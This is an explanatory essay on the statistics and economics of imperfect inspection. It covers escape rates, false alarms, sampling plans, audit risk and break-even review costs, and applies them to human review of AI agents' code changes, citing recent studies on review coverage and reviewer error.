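# Imperfect inspection: how often to review AI work when human reviewers miss defects

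## The inspection problem and the two errors a reviewer can make

Inspection is the examination of work to find faults before they do harm, as when factories check parts or programmers review one another's code. Inspectors miss some faults and sometimes object to work that is fine. Most inspection schedules rest on the assumption that an inspector who looks at a faulty item sees the fault, whereas the theory of imperfect inspection accounts for both kinds of error. The theory now matters to people who review the output of AI agents, which are programs that use language models to carry out long tasks with little supervision.

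Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes a month to a company's software, and 2% of them, or 20, are defective, meaning that each contains a fault the software's owner would want corrected before use. One person reviews the changes, and she finds 60% of the defects in those she reviews. If she reviews all 1,000 changes, she finds 12 defects and 8 get through. If she has time to review only half of them, chosen at random, she sees 10 defective changes and finds 6, so 14 get through. These figures are averages, and the 60% is an assumption for illustration.

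### The escape rate

The defect rate, p, is the share of items that are defective before any review, here 0.02. The review fraction, f, is the share of items that the reviewer examines. The detection probability, d, is the chance that one review finds a defect that is present, and the miss rate is 1 − d. An escaped defect is one that gets past every review and reaches use.

A defect can escape in two ways. Either nobody reviews the item, which happens to a share p(1 − f) of all items, or somebody reviews it and misses the defect, which happens to a share p f (1 − d). Adding the two gives the escape rate:

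p(1 − f) + p f (1 − d) = p(1 − f d)

With half the changes reviewed, 10 defects escape because nobody reviewed them and 4 because the reviewer missed them. With all changes reviewed, f is 1 and the escape rate is p(1 − d), so full coverage removes only the share d of the defects. In the example, 8 defects a month would still escape if every change were reviewed once.

Since f and d affect the result only through their product, a reviewer who reads everything and catches 60% of defects lets through as many as a flawless reviewer who reads a random 60% of the work. A company that says it reviews every change has therefore reported f but not d. At half coverage, raising d from 0.6 to 0.8 catches two more defects a month, as does raising coverage to two thirds with d still at 0.6.

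The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets audit standards in the United States, distinguishes sampling risk from nonsampling risk in *AS 2315*. Sampling risk comes from examining only part of the accounts. Nonsampling risk covers everything else, including the chance that an auditor examines every transaction and still fails to recognize a misstatement. In the wording in force until December 15, 2026, the board says that good planning and supervision can make nonsampling risk negligible. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, however, puts the lowest error rate at about one in a thousand, for very simple accept-or-reject tasks, and the usual rate for more complex tasks at 20% to 30%. According to the paper, training and better procedures can reduce such errors but never eliminate them. These figures come from people inspecting physical objects, so they don't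 settle what auditors can achieve, but they are a reason to require evidence from anyone who claims a negligible miss rate for difficult work.

The value of d depends on the review procedure as well as the reviewer. The PCAOB gives the example of an auditor who confirms the receivables in a company's books. This procedure cannot reveal receivables that the company never recorded, so d is zero for that kind of misstatement, however careful the auditor is. Similarly, a programmer who reads only the lines that an agent changed will have trouble finding a line that the agent should have changed but didn't. Because d varies by kind of defect, a single figure for it is always an average.

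The formula also assumes that the reviewer picks items at random, that every defect she finds gets a correct repair, and that her d stays the same however much she reads. The formula still works without the first assumption if f stands for the share of the defects that she looks at. For example, if she can tell which changes are risky and the half she picks contains 16 of the 20 defects, f is 0.8. She then finds 9.6 defects on average and 10.4 escape, instead of the 14 that escape when she picks at random. The last assumption is the most doubtful, since a tired reviewer probably misses more.

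### Two errors and three costs

A reviewer who passes a defective item makes a miss, also called a false negative or type II error. A reviewer who flags a sound item raises a false alarm, also called a false positive or type I error. The false alarm rate, a, is the chance that a review flags a sound item. Writers on manufacturing use other terms, such as "false conforming" for a miss and "false defective" for a false alarm in Maisano, Ferrara and Franceschini (2025), *Characteristic Curves for Multiple-Inspector Sampling Plans with Inspection Errors*. If the reviewer in the example had a false alarm rate of 5%, a full review would send back 49 of the 980 sound changes. Somebody would have to spend time on those 49, but they don't affect the escape rate, so a does not appear in the formula.

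The value of d depends on what counts as finding a defect. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested AI models as reviewers of wrong but plausible code changes. Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, at its high effort setting, accepted 28 wrong changes, and its reviews named the defect in 16 of them. It may have treated the behavior in question as not required by the task, but the study did not establish why it accepted these changes. Those 16 count as detections if d measures whether the reviewer notices the defect, but as misses if d measures whether the defective item is stopped. Calculating the escape rate requires the second definition, because a defect still reaches users if the reviewer describes it but approves the change.

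How much reviewing is worthwhile depends on the consequences of reviews, false alarms and escapes. A review takes the reviewer's time and delays the work. A false alarm leads people to re-examine or redo a sound item. An escape lets a defect cause harm in use. Fallahnezhad, Qazvini and Abessi (2018), in *Designing an economical acceptance sampling plan in the presence of inspection errors*, treat false acceptance as more costly than false rejection, because a bad part that passes can lead to system failure and loss of life. That is reasonable for aircraft parts but less clearly true of software, where an escaped defect may be a misplaced button and a false alarm may take up an engineer's afternoon.

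### Judging a lot by a sample

Inspectors often judge a whole batch, or lot, by examining only some of it. The simplest scheme is the single sampling plan, which NIST's *How do you Choose a Single Sampling Plan?* defines by two numbers, n and c. The inspector draws n items from the lot, accepts the lot if at most c of them turn out defective, and otherwise rejects it. Rejection can mean sending the lot back or, as in Fallahnezhad and colleagues' version, inspecting every item in it.

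Suppose the reviewer treats a month's changes as a lot, draws 50 and accepts the month if she flags at most one. On average, the sample contains one defective change and she finds 0.6 defects. Misses lower the number she flags and false alarms raise it, so the month can look better or worse than it is. A sampling plan can keep a very bad month from being released, but it removes few of the defects from an ordinary one. If she accepts this month after reviewing 5% of the changes, f d is 0.03 and about 19 of the 20 defects are released.

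Engineers developed such plans for cases where they couldn't check every item because the test destroyed it or cost too much. Reviewing an AI agent's work destroys nothing, but it can be expensive. The PCAOB justifies sampling by weighing the cost and time of examining everything against the harm from a wrong conclusion, and that reasoning largely applies here too.

### One chance to find a defect, or several

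So far each item has had one review and then gone out. Plenty of work is like this. Once a supplier ships a part or an agent emails a customer, the reviewer can no longer correct a defect she missed. The escape rate p(1 − f d) is then the only measure needed, and the only choices are how much to review and how well.

Other defects are persistent, meaning that they stay in place after a miss and an inspector can find them later. Airframes are the standard example. AFGROW's *Visual Inspection*, a section of a handbook on damage-tolerant design, lists several levels of recurring visual inspection, from walk-around checks to special examinations. A defect that mechanics find in an engine may date from its manufacture, as AviationPros' *Another Look at Visual Inspection* points out, and have been present during earlier checks.

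When defects persist, a reviewer can also choose how often to inspect. The inspection interval, T, is the time between successive inspections of the same system. The delay time is the time between when a defect appears and when it causes a failure. A miss does no harm if another inspection finds the defect within the delay time. If the 20 defects in the example all persist and the reviewer checks everything twice before any of them causes a failure, 8 remain after the first pass and 3.2 on average after the second. This calculation assumes that misses are independent, meaning that missing a defect once does not make a second miss more likely. There are good reasons to doubt that assumption.

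Whether a later inspection can still limit the harm from a defect in AI work depends on when the harm comes. If a change slowly corrupts a rarely used report, somebody may notice over the following months. A change that deletes customer records does its damage the first time it runs, and inspecting the code afterward can only help explain what happened.

### How engineers came to study inspectors' errors

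The designers of the standard sampling plans assumed that inspectors make no errors. According to Maisano and colleagues, this assumption persists in the US military standards and the international standard ISO 2859, and companies that use several inspectors in parallel often still calculate as if they had a single, infallible inspector.

Engineers could read about inspectors' errors as early as the 1930s, and by the 1950s researchers were publishing studies of inspectors' accuracy. Mathematical work followed, including McKnight's 1967 thesis, *An investigation of the effects of two types of inspector error*, on how both errors affect sampling plans. In *Some Theory on the Influence of the Inspector and Environmental Conditions* (1972), the statistician W. Edwards Deming offered a way to measure the inspector's influence on the results and advised on what records to keep to improve inspectors'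 performance. He meant the theory to cover instruments and automatic recorders as well as people.

*Statistically and economically based attribute acceptance sampling models with inspection errors* (1974), a dissertation from Virginia Polytechnic Institute, explains that people still assumed perfect inspection because it made the calculations easier. The dissertation reworked the usual formulas to account for both errors, then calculated the extra cost of using a plan designed for a perfect inspector when the actual inspector makes mistakes. In 1975 Hoag, Foote and Mount-Campbell did similar work for sequential plans, in which the inspector decides after each item whether to stop. Fallahnezhad and colleagues credit Raouf and colleagues with first asking how many times to inspect a part with several characteristics, given both errors and the cost of each inspection.

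Practice has been slow to follow. See and colleagues complain that the engineers who design a product often write its inspection procedure too, assuming that inspectors will be 100% accurate.

### Why AI output raises the question again

Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which others can review before merging it. AI agents created 17 million pull requests in March 2026 on GitHub, the largest site for such work, according to the notes for an interview with its chief operating officer on the podcast AI & I. In *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, Treude and Baltes (2026) cite a GitHub figure of more than 17 million for June. They also reviewed 50 documents on how agents are changing the process. The most common complaint, which appeared in 35 of them, was that reviewers cannot keep up. Nearly half of the documents came from vendors, some of whom sell remedies.

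He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed one software company through this change. Its pull requests grew 3.1 times in number, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share that got a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, so the first share is a generous measure of f. If volume and f in the running example changed by the same proportions, with p and d unchanged, escapes would rise from about 9 a month to about 37, mostly because of the higher volume.

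He and colleagues found no sign of such a rise, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Perhaps the AI's changes were less often defective, or the company's automated reviewers, which came to cover 84% of pull requests, caught defects in changes that people no longer reviewed. There may also have been defective changes that nobody had undone yet, and He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss many kinds of defect. Human coverage is not falling everywhere. In the repositories studied in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the share that merged all of their agents' pull requests without review dropped from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026.

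Most of this work is probably sound. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports that in popular repositories, agents' pull requests contain security smells (code patterns that hint at a vulnerability) no more often than people's do. Reviewing is dull when most changes are sound. At a defect rate of 2% and a d of 0.6, the reviewer in the example reads an average of 83 changes for each defect she finds.

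The defects that remain are often hard to see. In a 2025 survey of developers, reported in The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping*, 66% complained of AI solutions that were almost right. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) calls the extreme case silent semantic failure, where an agent submits a well-formed but wrong change in all five of its runs. This happened on 19 of 50 tasks with GPT-5 and on 4 of 50 with a Gemini model, both since superseded. The wrong changes tended to resemble one another, so a reviewer who reruns the agent and gets the same answer has learned little about whether it is right.

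In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced defects. Participants readily saw that something was wrong when a defect made the automated checks fail, but when the checks passed, they often missed the defect and remained confident. In a company that runs automated tests before review, the tests will already have caught many of the visible failures, so the reviewer will tend to be left with defects that don't make the tests fail.

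## What a review's findings show when the reviewer makes mistakes

A company usually estimates how often an AI agent's work is defective from how often reviewers object to it. This estimate can be far off, because reviewers raise false alarms and miss some defects. A company that knows how often reviewers make each kind of mistake can correct the estimate, but the corrected figure is often very uncertain when defects are rare.

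### The apparent defect rate

The apparent defect rate, p′, is the share of reviewed items that the reviewer flags. She flags a share d of the defective items and a share a of the sound ones, so

p′ = p d + (1 − p) a

Suppose the reviewer in the running example reads all 1,000 changes and has a false alarm rate of 3%. On average she flags 12 of the 20 defective changes and about 29 of the 980 sound ones, or 41 in all. Her records show a defect rate of 4.1%, about twice the true rate of 2%, because only 29% of the changes she flags are defective. A manager who treats 4.1% as the true rate will think the agent is worse than it is. He may also think the reviewer has caught all the defects, when 8 remain among the changes she passed.

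There are more false alarms than misses here because sound changes outnumber defective ones by 49 to 1. Misses matter more when defects are more common. At a defect rate of about 7%, the two errors cancel and p′ equals p. At 20%, she would flag only 14.4% of the changes. This reviewer's figures therefore overstate the defect rate when it is below about 7% and understate it when it is higher.

### Recovering the true rate

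Solving the formula for p gives

p = (p′ − a) / (d − a)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen correction and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the example, (0.0414 − 0.03) / 0.57 gives the true rate of 2%.

That calculation uses the average number of flags, but the actual number will vary from month to month. With 20 defects among the 1,000 changes, the number of flags has a standard deviation of about 6. Each extra flag adds 1/(d − a), or 1.75 defects, to the estimate, so the estimate has a standard deviation of about 10 defects, even though the reviewer has read every change. A month with 47 flags gives an estimate of 30 defects, and a month with 36 flags gives 11. With fewer than 30 flags, the estimate is negative.

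The corrected estimate becomes less stable as d, the share of defective changes the reviewer flags, gets closer to a, the share of sound changes she flags. If a weaker reviewer flags 20% of defective changes and 10% of sound ones, each extra flag adds ten defects to the estimate, and the estimate's standard deviation is about 96 defects when the true number is 20. If d equals a, her flags contain no information about p, the share of changes that are defective.

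The company also needs values for d and a, which it can get only by comparing reviews with known answers. When defects are rare, small errors in a distort the estimate most. If a is really 3% but the company believes it is 2%, it will estimate a defect rate of 3.7%, and if it believes a is 4%, it will estimate 0.25%. Errors in d matter less. If the company believes d is 0.5 or 0.7 when it is really 0.6, it will estimate 2.4% or 1.7%.

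A company can avoid most of this trouble by having a second person check the flags. If that person correctly picks out the 12 real defects among the 41 flagged changes, the false alarms no longer affect the estimate. It becomes 12/0.6, or 20 defects, with a standard deviation of less than 4. Programmers often do some of this checking already, by arguing with objections they think are wrong, but an AI agent that complies with every objection does not.

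### Accepting or rejecting a lot

Reviewers' errors also affect decisions about whole lots. An operating characteristic curve shows the probability that a sampling plan accepts a lot at each true defect rate. Ideally, the curve stays near 100% while the defect rate is tolerable, then falls steeply. Misses make the plan more likely to accept bad lots, and false alarms make it less likely to accept good ones. Together they flatten the curve, so the decision depends less on the lot's true defect rate.

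If a reviewer draws 60 items from a large lot and accepts the lot only when she flags none of them, she accepts it with probability (1 − p′)^60, where p′ is the probability that she flags a randomly drawn item.

| True defect rate | No errors | Misses only (d = 0.6) | Misses and false alarms (d = 0.6, a = 3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 16% |
| 2% | 30% | 48% | 7.9% |
| 5% | 4.6% | 16% | 2.7% |
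| 10% | 0.2% | 2.4% | 0.4% |

A reviewer who both misses defects and flags good work accepts only 2.7% of lots with 5% defects, which is fewer than a perfect reviewer accepts. This is because she rejects most lots, including 84% of those with no defects. She is only six times as likely to accept a defect-free lot as one with 5% defects, compared with 22 times for a perfect reviewer.

Plans that allow no flags are especially sensitive to false alarms. Chattinnawat (2013), in *Investigating design of zero acceptance number single sampling plans with inspection errors*, found that acceptance falls sharply even when both error rates are only 1%. False alarms must cause this drop, since misses can only raise acceptance. With a 1% false alarm rate, the 60-item plan rejects 45% of defect-free lots. Chattinnawat also found that using p′ in the usual binomial formula, as the table does, overstates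 acceptance compared with an exact calculation for lots of limited size.

The reviewer can allow some flags, but she then needs a much larger sample to separate good lots from bad ones. If she accepts lots with up to four flags in 60 items, she accepts 97% of defect-free lots but also 73% of lots with 5% defects. To accept 95% of the defect-free lots and reject 95% of the others, she would need a sample of between 550 and 600 items, while a perfect reviewer does slightly better with 60.

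The effect of inspection errors also depends on what happens after a lot is rejected. Khan and Duffuaa (2002), in *Effect of Inspection Errors on the Performance of Inspection Plans*, studied a plan for lots of 4,000 in which inspectors examine 150 items, accept the lot if they flag five or fewer, and otherwise inspect the whole lot. They compared perfect inspection with a 1% false alarm rate, a 15% miss rate, and both together. Misses raised the share of defects that got out at every incoming defect rate. False alarms lowered it, because they caused inspectors to examine more lots in full. A company whose inspectors raise many false alarms may therefore get safer products, but it does more inspection than it planned. Khan and Duffuaa recommend measuring inspectors' error rates by experiment and designing the plan around them.

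### What a clean record shows

Often a company has no flags to correct, because its reviewers have found nothing wrong. If a reviewer never raises false alarms, the probability that n reviews produce no finding is (1 − p d)^n. A defect rate high enough to push this probability below 5% is hard to reconcile with a clean record. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which the probability is exactly 5%, and it comes to about

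3 / (n d)

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. For a perfect inspector the bound is 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

After 60 reviews without a finding, a company that assumes perfect review will conclude that the defect rate, p, is probably below 5%. If the reviewer finds only 60% of defects (d = 0.6), the company can conclude only that p is probably below about 8%. Lowering that bound to 2% takes 150 clean reviews from a perfect reviewer, 250 from one who finds 60% of defects and 750 from one who finds 20%. A clean record gives no useful upper limit on p unless the company also has a lower limit on d.

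The PCAOB uses the same sample size in an example for auditors who test a company's controls. If they can tolerate a 5% rate of deviations (cases where staff didn't follow the control) and find none in 60 items, they may conclude that the sampling risk is acceptably low, which fits the 4.6% in the table. This rule is reasonable when any auditor would notice the deviation, such as a missing signature. But a reviewer may find only 60% of subtle faults in code, and the corresponding risk is then 16%.

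A long run without flags can also suggest that the reviewer's error rates have changed. Suppose the reviewer who normally raises false alarms on 3% of sound changes passes 200 changes in a row. Even if all the changes were sound, this would happen only about once in 440 runs at her usual rate. She may have become better at recognizing sound work, but it's at least as likely that she has stopped reading closely, in which case d has fallen as well.

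### Several inspectors on the same items

One response to an unreliable inspector is to add more inspectors. Maisano and colleagues derived operating characteristic curves for several inspectors who examine the same sample without seeing one another's verdicts. An item passes under a majority rule if most inspectors pass it, and under a unanimity rule only if all of them do.

In their example, a fashion house receives lots of 15 garments and has five inspectors examine three garments from each. It accepts the lot if at most one garment counts as defective. The hypothetical inspectors range from experts to novices. In the scenario with moderate error rates, they individually miss between 5.5% and 44.5% of defects and flag between 6% and 30% of sound garments. Under the majority rule, the curve still stays close to that of a perfect inspector. Under the unanimity rule, it drops so far that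 even very good lots usually fail.

Based on the five inspectors' individual error rates, a panel that judges each garment by majority vote misses 6.7% of defects and flags 4.3% of sound garments, so it accepts 99% of defect-free lots. If all five must pass a garment, the panel misses about one defect in 6,000, but it flags 66% of sound garments and accepts 26% of defect-free lots. Maisano and colleagues also tried combining the inspectors' verdicts on whole lots instead of on each garment, which made little difference.

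The paper concludes that a majority rule is robust even when a company knows its inspectors' error rates only roughly, but this holds only for inspectors who are usually right. If three reviewers each find 60% of defects and wrongly flag 3% of sound changes, a majority vote reduces false alarms to 0.3% but raises detection only from 60% to 65%. If each reviewer found 40% of defects, the majority would find 35%, which is worse than a single reviewer. In the paper's scenario with the highest error rates, two of the five hypothetical inspectors miss more than 80% of defects, and the curve for the majority rule moves away from the ideal one.

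Letting any one reviewer block a change (the unanimity rule) therefore makes more sense for hard-to-see defects. The three reviewers would then find 94% of defects and flag 8.7% of sound changes. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much effort it takes to clear the false alarms.

All these figures assume that the inspectors' errors are independent. Maisano and colleagues state this as a limitation, and point out that inspectors who never talk to each other can still tend to misjudge the same type of flaw. If the inspectors share such a tendency, the panel will miss far more than one defect in 6,000.

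### Audit risk

Financial auditing standards account for the possibility that an auditor misses something. The PCAOB's *AS 1101* defines audit risk as the risk that an auditor gives an inappropriate opinion on accounts that are materially misstated (roughly, wrong by enough to matter). Audit risk depends on how likely such a misstatement is and on detection risk, the risk that the auditor's procedures fail to find it. Detection risk depends on how effective the procedures are and how carefully the auditor applies them.

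An appendix to the PCAOB's sampling standard expresses the relationship as a product:

AR = IR × CR × AP × TD

AR is the audit risk the auditor is willing to accept. Inherent risk, IR, is the susceptibility of the accounts to misstatement before any controls, and control risk, CR, is the risk that the company's controls don't prevent or catch a misstatement. AP is the risk that the auditor's analytical procedures (such as comparing this year's figures with last year's) and other relevant tests also miss it. TD is the risk the auditor can then allow of wrongly accepting the accounts after detailed tests of a sample. IR × CR resembles the defect rate in the running example, and AP × TD resembles the miss rate.

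Auditors can use the model to decide how large a sample they need. Suppose an auditor wants an audit risk of 5%, sets inherent risk at its maximum of 100%, and judges CR to be 50% and AP to be 30%. TD can then be as high as 0.05 / (1 × 0.5 × 0.3), or about 33%, so a fairly small sample is enough. If neither the controls nor the other procedures provide any assurance, TD can be no higher than 5%, and the auditor needs a larger sample.

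A footnote to the appendix, however, assumes that nonsampling risk is negligible. If the auditor instead had a 20% chance of failing to recognize the misstatement even after examining every item, the detailed tests would succeed only if the sample was adequate and the auditor recognized the misstatement in it. When TD is 33%, the audit risk would rise from 5% to 7%. When the auditor relies on the detailed tests alone, it would rise from 5% to 24%, and no sample size could bring it below 20%.

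Larger samples don't correct for a reviewer's mistakes, because they reduce only sampling risk. *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), from the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, defines this as the risk that a conclusion from a sample differs from the one the auditor would reach "if the entire population were subjected to the same audit procedure." That full examination would still include the procedure's errors. So as the reviewer with a 3% false alarm rate checks more work, her observed rate gets closer to 4.1%, not to the true 2%.

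In the American standard, the British standard and its Irish counterpart, IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 530* (2022), non-sampling risk covers every reason for a wrong conclusion other than sampling. But the British and American standards give much more guidance on choosing a sample than on measuring how often auditors overlook misstatements in it. In a PCAOB example, an auditor finds $3,000 of overstatements in a sample of 50 items out of 1,000 and projects $60,000 for the whole. If auditors typically find only 60% of the overstated dollars in the items they examine, the better projection is $100,000.

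IFAC's *International Standard on Auditing 200* asks auditors for reasonable assurance, which it describes as a high but not absolute level because audits have inherent limitations. But a reader of an audit report can't tell how much of the remaining risk comes from the size of the sample and how much from the auditor missing errors in the items checked.

### Auditing AI output when errors are rare

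Two papers from 2026 apply similar reasoning to AI. In *More Claims, Less Evidence*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) consider a reviewer who can check only a few claims in a long AI-generated document. They ask how likely the document is to contain no false or unsupported claims if every claim checked turns out fine, and they call this probability the predictive value of a pass.

In the main example, a document is equally likely to be reliable or to contain two bad claims, and the reviewer checks five claims at random. With 10 claims, an unreliable document passes 22% of the time, and a pass raises the probability that the document is reliable from 50% to 82%. With 80 claims, an unreliable document passes 88% of the time, and a pass raises that probability only to 53%. Padding a document with true statements therefore makes it more likely to pass and makes a pass weaker evidence that it is reliable.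 To keep the probability of reliability after a pass at 80% or more, the reviewer has to check 5 claims out of 10 but 40 out of 80. The effect of padding is much weaker when the number of bad claims grows in proportion to the document.

Bańka and Chudziak confirmed these predictions on documents they assembled from two collections of labeled claims. Since they drew the claims at random and used the labels as a perfect verifier, the experiments mainly check the arithmetic. They acknowledge that they haven't tested real AI-generated documents or fallible reviewers. If a reviewer recognizes only 60% of the bad claims she checks, checking 40 of 80 claims gives a predictive value of 67%, compared with 80% for a perfect reviewer. She would have to check 67 claims to get back to 80%. Checking all 80 gives only 86%, so she can't reach a target of 90% in a single pass.

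Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, studies a different quantity, the calibration error of a model. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it's right 90% of the time when it states 90% confidence. This matters for review because a company might want to use an agent's stated confidence to decide which changes a person should read. Wang proved that, leaving aside constants and a logarithmic factor, no method based on a random set of m labeled answers can guarantee an estimation error smaller than

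(L ε / m)^(1/3)

where ε is the model's error rate and L limits how quickly the gap between confidence and accuracy can change as confidence changes. The bound shrinks as models improve, but more slowly than ε does, so it grows relative to the errors that remain. When m is well below 1/ε, the labeled answers will usually contain no errors at all, and no method can detect a calibration error as large as the error rate itself.

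With L at 1 and an error rate of 2%, Wang's rule for sizing test sets requires 20,000 labeled answers to measure calibration error to within one percentage point. The agent in the running example would take 20 months to produce that many. Estimating the defect rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes only about 800 correctly labeled changes. If the labels come from the reviewer with d at 0.6 and a at 3%, the company needs about 4,900, even if it knows both of her error rates exactly.

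Wang's bounds also assume correct labels. They allow for choosing which answers to label, and Wang shows that choosing them by the model's stated confidence reduces the number needed. Wang also proved that without any true labels, no number of verdicts from another AI model judging the answers can guarantee a useful estimate of calibration error. This is a worst-case result about judges whose accuracy is unknown. If a company has measured a judge's d and a against correct answers, and those values still hold for the new work, it can apply the Rogan-Gladen correction to the judge's flags as it would to a person's.

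## When a single review is worth its cost

Even if a company knows a reviewer's error rates exactly, her reviews may cost more than they save. At a defect rate of 2%, nearly all reviews find no defect, so the savings from the few that do must cover the cost of all the reviews.

### The break-even formula

Let r be the cost of one review, E the cost of an escape and F the cost of a false alarm. A review finds a defect with probability p d, which avoids an escape, and raises a false alarm with probability (1 − p) a. Its average net value is

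p d E − r − (1 − p) a F

*Selection of Quality-Inspection Procedures for Short-Run Productions* (Franceschini, Galetto and colleagues, 2018) uses a cost model that also includes the cost of repairing the defects that inspectors find. The model gives the same formula if E is the cost of an escape minus the cost of repairing the defect at review.

Suppose the reviewer in the running example takes 20 minutes per review and her time costs $1 a minute, so r is $20. An escape costs $2,000. Ignoring false alarms, a review is worth its cost only if p d is above 20/2,000, or 1%. With d at 0.6, the defect rate must be above 1.67%. A perfect reviewer would break even at a defect rate of 1%.

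At the actual rate of 2%, each review prevents an average of $24 in losses from escaped defects, a gain of $4 after the cost of the review, or $4,000 a month for all 1,000 changes. A manager who assumed that the reviewer finds every defect would expect a gain of $20,000. If the reviewer also flags 3% of sound changes and each false alarm costs $100, false alarms add $2.94 to the cost of the average review, and she needs a d of at least 0.57 to break even. At 0.6, the company gains about $1,060 a month from $20,000 worth of reviewing, so a small error in any of these estimates could mean that it is losing money.

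The cost of an escape is usually the hardest number to find. Franceschini and colleagues point out that it can include damage to a company's image. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, thinks that damage to reputation makes up most of the cost and is hard to quantify. A company can partly avoid this problem by calculating the value of E at which reviewing breaks even, which is about $1,910 here. It then only has to judge whether an escape costs more or less than that. If it wrongly assumed that its reviewer finds every defect, it would calculate a break-even value of about $1,150 and pay for reviews that lose money whenever an escape actually costs between $1,150 and $1,910.

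Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, proposes a similar break-even figure for AI tools that save time but let more errors through. One of his examples comes from an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which consultants did a task that GPT-4 handles badly. Those without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes, and 60% got it right. Lijo divides the minutes saved by the increase in the error rate and finds that GPT-4 was worth using on this task only if a wrong answer takes less than about 47 minutes to fix.

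Morey (1968), in *A Criterion for the Economic Application of Imperfect Inspections*, gives a rule for deciding whether to inspect equipment that may have failed without anyone noticing. The rule uses the penalty costs and the likelihood that an inspection detects an existing failure. If the engineer knows the distribution of failure times, the conditions are necessary and sufficient, so they determine whether inspection is worthwhile in every case. If the engineer knows only that the equipment wears out, Morey offers a sufficient condition, which leaves some cases undecided.

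### Reviewing everything or nothing

If the company reviews a random share f of its N changes, the total value is N f times the average value of one review. Each additional review adds the same amount on average, so the company should review everything if that amount is positive and nothing if it is negative. Reviewing a random half can be optimal only if that amount is zero, because every share then gives the same total.

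W. Edwards Deming popularized this rule among quality engineers in his book *Out of the Crisis*. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains that a factory should inspect every incoming part if the share that is defective exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of repairing a product that contains a bad one. If the share is lower, it should inspect none. One of Deming's examples is a television maker that paid $0.30 to test each integrated circuit and $30 to repair a television with a faulty one. The break-even rate was 1%, but only 0.015% of the circuits were defective, so testing them all wasted nearly $18 for every 60 circuits.

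In another example, a department store could check a transaction for $0.25 or correct a mistake later for $500. Checking would break even if 0.05% of transactions contained mistakes. The actual rate was 0.1%, so the store did best to check every transaction.

Deming's rule takes the inspector to be perfect. The all-or-none result survives inspection errors as long as they are independent from item to item, because they change the value of a review but leave it the same for every item. They do move the break-even defect rate, which becomes

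(r + a F) / (d E + a F)

In the running example, this is 1.91%. In Deming's store, checkers who found fewer than half of the mistakes would cost more than they saved. Checkers who found every mistake but also queried 3% of the correct transactions would also cost more than they saved if each query cost more than about $8.

The rule also assumes that someone tests the finished product before it ships, and that the product fails this test exactly when the part is defective. A defective part that skips inspection then leads to a repair but never reaches a customer. Few companies have a test that good for an AI agent's work, so their figure for E has to include harm to users.

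### Where the all-or-none rule fails

The straight line holds only if every change is equally likely to be defective. If the reviewer can identify the riskier half of the changes, which has 16 of the 20 defects in the earlier example, reviewing that half is worth about $7,750 a month, while reviewing the other half loses about $6,690. The company should still review all or none of each half, but reviewing only the riskier half gains about seven times as much as reviewing everything.

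The cost per review may also rise with the number of reviews. If the first 500 reviews in a month cost $20 each and the rest need overtime at $30, each of the first 500 yields a small gain and each additional review loses about $9, so reviewing only half the changes is best even when they all look alike. A fixed limit on reviewer hours has a similar effect, though dividing those hours among different checks is a separate problem.

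The most useful exception is when one inspection gives information about other items. Suppose the agent works in sessions of 20 changes. In nine sessions out of ten it makes no mistakes, and in the tenth it misunderstands the task and 20% of its changes are defective. The average defect rate is still 2%, and reviewing every change is worth about $21 a session. If the reviewer instead reads five changes and continues only if she finds a real defect, the value rises to about $159 a session. She misses just over half of the bad sessions, but she reads only five changes in each good session instead of 20.

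Sampling can also reveal that the defect rate has changed. Hald (1978), in *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes*, considers a factory whose normal defect rate is acceptably low. If the rate never changed, the factory should accept every lot without inspection, but sooner or later the process goes wrong and produces bad lots until somebody notices. Hald treats the cost of sampling as what the factory pays for protection against those lots. He also thinks that the rate usually varies from lot to lot even in normal production, so sampling also serves to sort good lots from bad.

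An AI agent's defect rate could jump when its developer updates the model or when the company gives it a new kind of work. Suppose the agent has improved to a defect rate of 1%, so the company stops full review but still reads 50 changes a month. Those reviews cost about $550 a month more than they save. If the defect rate then rose to 10%, reviewers would find at least two real defects in the monthly sample 81% of the time, compared with less than 4% at the old rate. Full review at the new rate is worth about $97,000 a month, so the sample pays for itself if, about once every 15 years, it leads the company to resume full review a month earlier.

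Deming did not mean "no inspection" literally either. According to SPC for Excel, a factory must still inspect enough to know that its supplier's process is stable. Baudin describes a supplier with three defective parts in its last million, delivered in lots of 1,000. Sampling helps little at that defect rate, because inspecting 510 parts from a lot only raises the chance that the lot is defect-free from 99.6% to 99.8%. He would accept the lots uninspected. If a single defective part turned up, he would treat it as evidence that the supplier's process had changed and inspect everything until the problem was solved.

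Deming hoped that factories would improve their processes until they could stop inspecting every part. In 1985 Papadakis, who supervised work on inspection technology for a manufacturer, examined several cases from industry. The factories' practice agreed with Deming's criterion, and full inspection saved money where the criterion required it. In several cases, however, the process never improved enough for full inspection to end.

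### Several inspection stages

Work often passes through more than one inspection before release, and each inspection changes the defect rate for the next. If an automated reviewer removes half of the 20 defects before the human reviewer starts, the rate falls to 1%, and each of her reviews loses about $11 because she has fewer defects to find.

*The Analysis of a Simple Class of Multistage Inspection Plans* (1966) showed that, under certain conditions, the cheapest plan is to inspect either the whole batch or none of it at each stage. But when inspection is imperfect, according to *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process* (1974), the best policy at each stage is usually to inspect in one range of conditions and not in another, though there are exceptions.

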